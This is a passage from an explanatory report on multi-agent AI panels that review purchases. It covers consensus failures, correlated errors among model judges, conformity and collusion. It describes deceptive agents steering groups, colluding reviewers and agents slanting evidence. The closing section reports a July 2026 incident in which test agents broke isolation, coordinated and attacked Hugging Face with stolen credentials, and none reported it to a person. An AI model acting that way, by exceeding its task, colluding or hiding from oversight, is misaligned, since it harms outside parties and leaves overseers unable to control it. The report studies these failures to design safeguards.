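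Large groups still have difficulty agreeing. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of these small networks but almost none with 100 agents. De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024) found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that the majority has less influence on agents as a group grows, until coordination becomes practically impossible. The size at which this happens rises steeply with a model's language ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how well agents read a list of opinions. They recognise a clear majority at any length but miss a slim one when the list is long. Software doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to use it to count the opinions.

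*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models on a task closer to a business decision. Each agent held one private fact, and the group had to work out how many workers a shift needed in each of three roles. After ten rounds, groups of four that shared their reasons ended within one worker of each other in 92.9% of runs, compared with 8.8% for groups that exchanged only numbers. On a harder task, six agents had to spot a duplicate contract and a cancelled one, and even groups that shared their reasons agreed in only 41.7% of runs. Groups of Claude Sonnet or Opus agents agreed on an accurate answer to this task in 78 of 80 runs, while groups of GPT-5.6 agents did so in 10 of 120.

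Gao never asked the agents to agree, so they might have done better if told to. The group's official decision was the median of its members' numbers, which was accurate in 68.3% of runs with explanations on the harder task. The median therefore often gave a good answer while the agents still disagreed.

Agents can also stall when they need the same resources. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a classic puzzle in which five philosophers at a round table share five forks, and each needs two to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and waits for another, they deadlock and nobody eats. When all the agents acted at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that chose at random. Gemini stopped deadlocking when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each action, or when they had a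 rule about which fork to pick up first. Two buying agents could get stuck the same way if each reserved part of a shared budget and waited for the rest.

A low deadlock rate doesn't guarantee progress, however. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) reports that, in a version of the problem where agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.7 deadlocked in 10% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but none of its philosophers ever ate.

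Other groups agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. Among groups in which every human had spoken, the humans reached full agreement 51% of the time. The agents, running on a DeepSeek model, did so 85% of the time in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao then reworded the puzzle so that the model could not just recall the well-known solution. In reasoning mode, 99% of groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3-14B, which often stalled in the number game, reached a wrong consensus in 42% of groups on the original puzzle.

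*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also suggests that hasty agreement is common. It identified premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents' exchanges, and in 834 records it found groups that kept switching or splitting between answers. No agent in these experiments was asked to approve a real payment, so how often a purchasing panel would stall or agree too soon is unknown.

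### Voting compared with consensus in debate

*Debate or Vote* (2025) reports that debates among agents typically end in a vote or a similar rule. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting worked better for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but agents had to talk for three rounds before voting, so the averages are a poor measure of the speed of voting itself. Most votes succeeded at the first opportunity.

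Approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes, was the exception. It produced no decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often voted for every answer, leaving the answers tied. A company that asks its reviewers to mark every acceptable quotation could run into the same problem.

The 13.2% advantage of voting on reasoning tasks is less reliable than it looks. It averages gains of 13.1, 0.2 and 26.4 points on three tests. The largest gain arose partly because the smaller Llama model failed to follow instructions under consensus. That gain disappeared with the larger model, which followed them. Consensus did better than voting on questions that the supplied text could not answer, especially when it required unanimity. This fits the pattern that stricter thresholds reduce false approvals, because recognising that a question has no good answer resembles refusing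 a bad purchase.

More discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. Having every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy by 3.3%, and letting agents see one another's previous solutions but not discuss them raised it by 7.4%. Both results support blind voting.

### Why a deadline needs refusal by default

Agents reviewing a purchase may never agree, so the vote needs a deadline. The system can't wait indefinitely for missing votes, because a crashed reviewer looks the same as a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that, if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement when even one participant might crash. The company still has to decide what happens to the purchase if the deadline passes without agreement.

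Refusing a stalled purchase is cheaper on average than approving it only if more than one in eleven stalled proposals is bad. In the earlier example, only 2% of all proposals are bad, so if stalls happened at random, refusal would forgo $392 on average and approval would lose $80. But reviewers are more likely to be divided over a doubtful purchase, and if approval were the default, an attacker who could stall the group would get any purchase approved. The company can also usually resubmit a refused purchase, but it may not be able to recover a payment.

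Refusing every proposal that the group hasn't agreed on by the deadline is expensive if the group often stalls. Suppose the reviewers had to reach consensus and failed about a quarter of the time, as Qwen3-14B did in the number game even when told that everyone was honest. These refusals would cost about $96 per proposal, compared with $4.04 for all the mistakes of an independent three-of-five vote. The number game is a poor predictor of how often reviewers would stall on a purchase, but the difference in cost is large.

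Voting is also less vulnerable to sabotage than a discussion that must end in unanimity, which one reviewer can block by always refusing or staying silent. On a three-of-five panel, one such reviewer raises the share of good purchases refused from 0.86% to 5.2%, and blocking every purchase takes three.

A longer deadline helps only sometimes. On Gao's easier task, the share of runs with accurate agreement rose from 37% after two rounds to 92% after ten when agents shared their reasons, but on the harder task it rose only from 31% to 38%. Of 193 runs on the harder task that were accurate at some point, 37 later lost that accuracy at least once. The $4,000 also stays reserved while the agents deliberate. A company may therefore do better with a short deadline, after which the software releases the money and passes urgent purchases to a person.

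## Why do several AI reviewers approve the same mistake?

AI reviewers approve the same mistake because developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, and because the reviewers on a panel usually read the same evidence. A vote can correct a mistake that only one or two reviewers make, but not a shared failure, in which several reviewers make the same mistake for a common reason. The false approval rates worked out earlier apply only if reviewers make errors independently, so a real panel will probably approve more bad purchases than those rates suggest.

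### Where shared failures come from

The simplest cause is shared evidence. Suppose a forged quotation offers a machine for $4,000 and gives its usual price as $6,000. If the reviewers have no other source for the usual price, five of them could all approve the purchase even if they reason in completely different ways.

Similar training can also lead AI reviewers to approve the same mistake. Software engineers found a similar problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority's output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 and found that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar backgrounds tend to misread a specification in the same way.

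Programs written by language models also fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Their failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. If purchase reviews follow the same pattern, reviewers will be most likely to fail together on unusual purchases, where the company most needs a second opinion.

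*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard of 349, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These figures show that models share misconceptions, but they don't give the failure rate of a panel. Reviewers can only approve or reject a purchase, so two that are both wrong always give the same answer. A company therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong together.

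Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A reviewer built on the same model as the buying agent could accept a bad proposal for the same reason, and so could an AI manager that shares a model with its subordinate.

Shared knowledge explains only part of this agreement, because models also seem to share habits of response. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. An irrelevant feature of a quotation, such as its layout, might sway all five reviewers the same way, though the experiment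 didn't test anything like that.

### One blind spot in a panel of five

Suppose each of the five reviewers still wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases, but half of those errors come from a blind spot all five share. All five reviewers then approve the same 5% of bad purchases. On the other 95%, each reviewer errs independently 5.26% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526).

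Outside the blind spot, at least three of the five approve a bad purchase only 0.135% of the time. The false approval rate of a three-of-five rule is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00135 = 0.0513

or about 5.1%, compared with 0.86% when all errors were independent. The vote removes nearly all of the independent errors and none of the shared ones. Requiring more approvals barely helps, because in the blind spot all five reviewers approve. The costs below use the earlier assumptions for a purchase that could lose $400,000, and assume that errors on good purchases remain independent.

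| Approvals needed | False approvals, independent errors | False approvals, shared blind spot | Cost per proposal, independent errors | Cost per proposal, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.13% | $71.84 | **$413.58** |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 5.00% | **$35.61** | $432.21 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | $160.61 | $560.53 |

The higher stakes justified requiring a fourth approval when errors were independent, but with the blind spot, a fourth approval costs more in refused good purchases than it saves. Even the three-of-five rule is now worse than refusing every proposal, which would mean forgoing only $392 per proposal.

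Unanimous approval also becomes much weaker evidence. Five approvals multiply the odds that a purchase is good by 59,049 if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only by about 12 with the blind spot, because all five then approve 59% of good purchases and 5% of bad ones. A three-to-two vote in favour is better evidence in this example. It multiplies the odds by about 59, because the refusals show that the purchase isn't in the blind spot. Companies still shouldn't prefer split votes, because in practice four reviewers may share a blind spot that the fifth lacks, and then one refusal is much weaker evidence that the purchase is outside it.

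### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Call the average correlation between two reviewers' errors ρ. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. The average of n equally variable votes then has a variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would have with independent votes. The effective number of votes is therefore

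n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent votes. The five reviewers with the blind spot have a correlation of 0.47 on bad purchases and are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

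*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench, they chose the better of two AI responses. Kohli recorded which questions each model got wrong, averaged the correlation between their errors over all 36 pairs of models and put the result into the formula. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the same models had erred independently.

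| Dataset | Effective votes, out of 9 | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy if votes were independent | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting, and it matched the best single judge only on MNLI. When all nine models agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

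Two features of the study may make panels look worse than they are. First, the correct answer in the first three datasets was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and it did no better on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut. Second, the best judge is known only in hindsight. A company picking one model without test data would on average have scored 67.5% on MNLI, compared with the panel's 72%.

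Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are more strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20 and were worth 2.77 votes, but they were right only 66% of the time on average. By these figures, two of the small models are wrong together on about 16% of comparisons, and two of the large ones on about 5%. The effective number of votes measures only how correlated the reviewers' errors are, so a company also needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong.

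### What the average correlation hides

Two panels with the same error rates and the same correlation can also perform very differently. Suppose three reviewers each approve 10% of bad purchases, and any two of them err together on 5%. The correlation is 0.44 and the panel is worth about 1.6 votes. These figures fit two opposite situations:

- One blind spot covers all three reviewers. They all approve the same 5% of bad purchases and otherwise never err together. A two-of-three rule and a unanimous rule then both approve 5% of bad purchases.
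- Each pair of reviewers has its own blind spot, which the third doesn't share. A two-of-three rule then approves 15% of bad purchases, which is worse than using one reviewer, while a unanimous rule approves none.

A company therefore has to measure directly how often all its reviewers are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this the co-failure rate and points out that it limits how accurate any vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can be, because when every answer is wrong, there is no right one to choose. For purchases, it limits the share of bad ones that can be blocked, because a purchase that every reviewer approves passes any k-of-n rule.

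Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. In a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, this happened on 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among the models could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. The gap between the predicted and measured rates grew with the number of models, as it would if every model failed on a few problems for a common reason, like the blind spot in the example.

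The format of the question mattered too. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but every model failed the same ten when they had to write their own answers. Approving or refusing a purchase is closer to multiple choice, but a panel of five may all fail together more often than Chen's dozens of models did, because there are fewer chances that one of them picks the right option by luck. The counts are also small, and Chen's paper is a preprint by a single author.

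### Where voting does help

Voting works best when the reviewers are about equally good and err for different reasons. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer from each of three different models of similar quality. The mixed group's majority was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. On an easier set of mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. When Chen combined models without matching their quality, the majority usually did worse than its best member, as in the earlier example of one strong reviewer and two weak ones.

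Repeated votes from a single model, which barely helped in Li and Hai's data, are also unreliable in larger numbers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 25 answers from each of five open-weight models to yes-or-no questions on facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They combined the answers by five rules:

1. Take the majority answer.
2. Take the answer given with the highest stated confidence.
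3. Weight each vote by its stated confidence.
4. Weight each vote by how popular the model expects its answer to be.
5. Take the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

No voting rule consistently beat a single answer, even when the researchers pooled all 125 votes. Making the models' answers more random changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. On the expert questions, the individual models were right 10% to 28% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would achieve. By Condorcet's theorem, adding votes at that accuracy makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

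The study was too small to rule out modest gains from repeated votes, with only 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind. On the factual questions, for example, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the margin of error was wide enough that this could be chance. The study does show that a company can't assume repeated votes will help without testing them.

Disagreement among reviewers is often more informative than agreement. On the MNLI benchmark, Kohli's panel of models was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when at least one model dissented. A company can use split votes to decide which purchases need a closer look, as long as it doesn't treat a unanimous vote as proof that a purchase is sound.

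### Mixing model families

Building each reviewer on a model from a different company helps less than one would expect. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Models from different companies may make similar errors because they are similarly capable, but neither study establishes the cause.

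Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation much more. In the RewardBench tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the accuracy of the majority rose only from 90% to 91.5%, and the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models were barely better than the small ones, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

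Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, suggest choosing each new model by how much information it adds to the panel. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this worked better than picking the most accurate models. They also prove that, in their model of correlated errors, adding reviewers never brings the error rate to zero. If every reviewer is right 90% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, even an infinitely large panel is wrong 3.5% of the time.

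In results for generated code, the choice of models mattered more than variety alone. Groups of five programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the gain that independence would have allowed, compared with 44% for mixed groups. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable overall (0.94 versus 0.91), probably because the researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, which left more programs from the stronger models. For purchase reviews, a company should look for models that are both accurate and different from one another, and should not accept a much weaker reviewer just for variety.

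### Weighting votes for shared errors

Software can also discount votes from reviewers that tend to err together. If three reviewers usually make the same mistakes, their three approvals should count for little more than one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that ignoring such links can reverse the answer the votes support. Their method outperformed the usual ones on three real datasets.

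*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality that judges are supposed to measure from other things that sway several of them at once, such as a response's length or style. The method doesn't need correct answers to learn from, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. It assumes that quality is what the judges' scores most have in common. That assumption would be risky for purchases, because a persuasive forgery could influence the reviewers more than the purchase's real merits do. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption may fail.

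Other results are less encouraging. In Kohli's tests, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A method that directly used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses trusted examples to choose among a plain majority, a 75% majority and two methods that account for shared errors. On eight new datasets, it chose the plain majority every time.

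Weighting the votes differently can't fix the blind spot in the five-reviewer example. All five reviewers approve the bad purchases, just as they approve most good ones, so the company can't use the votes to tell them apart. Weighting can only lower the company's confidence in unanimous approval. To find out which unanimously approved purchases are bad, the company needs information that the reviewers didn't have.

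### Checks from outside the panel

An outside check uses a source that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that repeated answers help in mathematics and programming because a proof checker or a test can identify the correct one. For the $4,000 purchase, ordinary software could compare the price with past invoices, look up the supplier in an official register and search the company's inventory for an equivalent item. Earlier invoices showing $2,500 would contradict the forged quotation's claim that the usual price is $6,000.

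If such checks catch four-fifths of the bad purchases in the blind spot, the false approval rate of the three-of-five rule falls from 5.1% to 1.1%. With $400,000 at stake, the expected cost per proposal falls from about $414 to $94, not counting any good purchases that the checks block. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring the rate below 5%.

The check must not rely on evidence from the buying agent or the supplier. If the agent supplies the past invoices, a false invoice can cause both the check and the reviewers to err. Likewise, a phone call to confirm the supplier's bank details should go to a number already on file, not the one on the quotation. A company can also give its reviewers different records, such as price history to one and inventory to another, so that one false document is less likely to mislead them all. Some questions, such as whether a new tool will be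 useful, can't be checked against records, so the company can rely only on the judgement of the reviewers or a person.

The company can also use the planted proposals described earlier to estimate how large the blind spot is, by counting how many get past every reviewer. This takes many proposals, because even if none of 60 gets unanimous approval, the true rate could still plausibly be 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 with no unanimous approvals. When it analyses the results, the company should count proposals rather than votes. In up to 28% of one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a difference looked statistically significant when ten judges' votes were treated as independent, but not when the results were analysed by item. Planted proposals can reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so the company should add to the set any bad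 purchase that later gets past the whole panel.

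## How can discussion, collusion or duplicate voters distort a vote?

Reviewers that judge purchases well on their own can still approve a bad one if they see one another's votes too early, all read the same slanted summary, or share the panel with dishonest voters. Unlike shared failures that need no contact between reviewers, these distortions come from how the company runs the vote, so a better procedure can prevent many of them. The main safeguards are secret first ballots, evidence that reviewers gather themselves, medians instead of averages, and a fixed list of voters. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on language models, but not on purchasing panels.

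### Following an early majority

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating independently. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured this bias in 12 open-weight models by showing each model seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer to a question. Across nine tasks, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3% of the time, compared with 32% for people in a similar experiment from 1990. One small model switched 40.8% of the time, and the others did so at most 16.9% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the average rate to 6.7%.

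Meaningless labels changed these rates. A model told it belonged to Group Blue conformed 16.4% of the time if the wrong peers were also blue, but only 4.2% if they were green. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the majority's own group made no difference. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, an ally from outside that group made the model more likely to follow the majority. A company therefore shouldn't count on one sceptical reviewer to keep the others from following a wrong majority, and its software should remove names and model families from any votes that reviewers see.

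The effect of conformity depends on the approval threshold. Suppose the five reviewers vote independently, see the tally and may then switch to the majority side. Under a three-of-five rule, switching doesn't change the result, but it can hide a split that might have prompted a closer look. Under a four-of-five rule, a bad purchase that starts with three approvals should fail, but it passes if either dissenter switches. If each dissenter switches 13.3% of the time, false approvals rise from 0.046% to 0.25%.

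Open voting in sequence is riskier, because later voters may follow early votes that don't reflect what the panel would otherwise have decided. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that conformity improved accuracy in fact-checking under reliable conditions but could produce confident errors when the early majority was wrong. Suppose reviewers follow their own findings until one side leads by two votes, and the rest then copy that side. With honest reviewers, false approvals under a three-of-five rule rise only from 0.86% to 1.5%. But two dishonest reviewers that vote first can get every bad purchase approved, compared with 27% in a secret vote. This example is a worst case, because real models copy much less consistently.

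A secret first ballot, also called blind voting, removes the pressure on that vote and requires no extra resources.

### Persuasion by one agent

A reviewer can also change the others' minds by arguing. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 500 cases where it read peer messages supporting a wrong answer. It adopted that answer in 64.4% of cases when the message only stated it. The rate rose to 78.2% when the message added reasoning that proved nothing, and to 87.0% when it added wrong reasoning specific to the question. The researchers chose cases in which the model was likely to give way, so the differences are more informative than the rates. The differences suggest that a dishonest reviewer is more persuasive when it writes a detailed justification, even if the reasoning is bad.

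A single opponent can persuade an agent to abandon a correct answer. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), an agent with a correct answer debated either one or three agents that held a wrong one. On exam-style questions, the group of three changed the agent's mind less often than the single opponent did, but on a second dataset, groups of three or four had more influence. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with them, though the effect varied a lot between models and tasks.

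Asking reviewers how confident they are won't show a company which ones went along with the others. According to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 before the switch. The models' initial confidence barely predicted which answers they would change. Comparing the final votes with the first ballot works better because it shows who changed sides after the discussion.

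### When discussion is worth having

Discussion improves some decisions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with voting by independent agents, using the same amount of computation for each. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate for two models, and the gain for a third was small enough to be due to chance. With all three models, however, debating agents more often agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. These errors could easily cancel out the gain for a company that treats unanimity as reassurance.

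The arguments themselves led agents both to correct mistakes and to make new ones. In the five-agent debates of *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents changed their answers 487 times only after reading their peers' full reasoning. They corrected a mistake 146 times, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 166 times, and exchanged one wrong answer for another 175 times. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that a single agent could turn a group's result from a loss into a gain by following a better majority, or from a gain into a loss by following a worse one. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that successful debates depended on agents' ability to overturn a wrong consensus, which majority pressure discourages.

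Discussion helps most when reviewers know different things, as the agents in Gao's staffing task did. For example, one reviewer of the $4,000 purchase may have found an identical machine in the inventory, and the others need to hear about it.

The company can get this benefit and keep the first votes independent by having reviewers vote secretly, exchange evidence without revealing their votes, and then vote secretly again. A reviewer that changes a refusal to an approval should name the fact that prompted the change so that software or a person can check it. The experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues support having agents draft their own answers first, but none of these studies tested the whole procedure.

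### The summary that every reviewer reads

Secret ballots don't help if the buying agent writes the only account of the purchase that the reviewers see. The agent could say that a new machine will replace a broken one and leave out that a technician has already repaired the old one. Five honest reviewers would then be voting on the agent's summary, so their approval would be weak evidence that the purchase was justified.

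Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) come closest to testing this in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. They studied groups of seven agents, in which three draft an answer, three revise it and the seventh writes the final version. In a reading test, the seventh agent couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the others, each of which had only part of it. The group answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for the seventh agent alone. When the researchers told one of the three revising agents to argue for a wrong answer and against the right one, the group's accuracy fell to 44.3%.

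The same weakness appeared on general questions. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model when it worked alone and 49.2% as the final agent of a group. One deceptive agent in the group reduced that to 37.9%, which erased the group's entire benefit. These models are old, but larger final models were not consistently harder to fool on this task.

False information did more damage than missing information. In the reading test, removing the deceptive agent along with its part of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points. Deception did less harm when the agents informing the final model could all read the whole passage. In that setup, with Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. These results qualify the earlier suggestion to give reviewers different records. If only one reviewer can see the inventory, no other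 reviewer can contradict a false report about it, so at least two should be able to see each important record.

Wolf and colleagues also tested defences. The best one in the reading test grouped the three revising agents' messages by similarity and discarded the smaller group, which restored accuracy to 82%. Having the final model answer several times from different subsets of the messages and taking a vote restored it to only 61%. On general questions, discarding the smaller group restored the full benefit. But this method is suitable only if the minority is lying, and on a purchasing panel the minority could be the one reviewer that noticed the forgery.

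A simpler option for a purchasing panel is for the company to send reviewers the original quotation and let them look up prices and inventory without going through the buying agent. The company should also write the question and the reviewers' instructions itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) warns that small changes to the context could alter whose opinion a group of models follows, and that even an irrelevant attribute such as shirt colour might come to signal status.

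An agent that controls the agenda can also resubmit a proposal after the panel refuses it. If a three-of-five panel wrongly approves 0.86% of bad purchases and its errors are independent each time, an agent that submits the same bad purchase 50 times has a 35% chance of getting it approved. Software should therefore link a new proposal to earlier refusals and require new evidence before the panel votes again.

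### One extreme score

Some panels give scores instead of votes. Suppose each reviewer gives the purchase a risk-tolerance score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means that the risk is more acceptable, and the panel's combined score must reach 3.5. The scores are:

2, 2, 3, 2, 10

If the software uses the average score, 3.8, the purchase passes, although four of the five reviewers consider it too risky. If it uses the median, the middle score when the scores are sorted, the purchase fails because the median is 2. Even if a second reviewer gave a 10, the median would be at most 3.

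Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove in *RoPoLL*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that a single corrupted judge can shift a panel's average by any amount, however many judges there are. This result holds only if scores can fall outside the permitted scale. If software rejects scores outside 0 to 10, one of five reviewers can move the average by at most two points, which was still enough to pass the purchase in the example.

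The paper replaces the average with the geometric median, which DecentLLMs also uses. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. Acharya and colleagues show that it tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. They tested it with 13 models as judges and corrupted up to 50% of the scores. When the false scores looked plausible on each criterion but not in combination, the geometric median reduced the error by about 19% compared with averaging. When the false scores were wildly out of range, it reduced the error by orders of magnitude, but a simple range check would catch many of those scores.

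Scores can be corrupted without an attacker. A judge may rate everything near the maximum, or produce output that the software can't read and records as all zeros. Unreadable output made up 3.4% of the results on one benchmark, and 33% of the smallest judge's results on that benchmark's multilingual questions. Averaging is still the better choice when errors are small and harmless.

Taking the median also removes the effect of a lone reviewer that is right. If four reviewers give a purchase 4 and the fifth gives it 0 because the supplier's bank account belongs to someone else, the average of 3.2 blocks the purchase, but the median of 4 lets it through. A company that uses medians should therefore have a person look at any very low score.

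### Reviewers that work together

A k-of-n vote limits a dishonest reviewer to one vote, but several dishonest reviewers can combine their votes. The table shows how many bad purchases pass if some of the five reviewers always approve and each honest reviewer is wrong 10% of the time.

| Reviewers that always approve | False approvals, 3 of 5 needed | False approvals, 4 of 5 needed |
|---|---|---|
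| 0 | 0.86% | 0.046% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 19% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Under a three-of-five rule, two colluding reviewers can't approve a purchase by themselves, but they need only one honest reviewer to approve it by mistake. Requiring a fourth approval reduces their influence about tenfold but also blocks more good purchases.

Choosing reviewers by lot makes collusion harder to arrange. The Venetian Republic similarly used five random draws and four secret votes to elect its doge. If a company has 20 reviewers, three of them corrupt, and draws five at random for each purchase, all three end up on the same panel only 0.9% of the time. The draw must happen after the proposal is final, or the buying agent could wait for a favourable panel. Wolf and colleagues took their random-subset defence from the Venetian system, but they didn't test random selection of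 reviewers.

### How agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that the honest agents in a large group would restrain the others. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

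Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One refused to take part, and another avoided disrupting Hugging Face's systems but kept using stolen credentials.

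No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting what others were doing. Some thought it wasn't their job, and some saw no way to do it. Others raised the matter with fellow agents instead, much as a reviewer might report suspected collusion to the rest of the panel.

Objections sometimes worked. One agent asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. In a different case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. A rule that treated silence as refusal would have stopped that plan.

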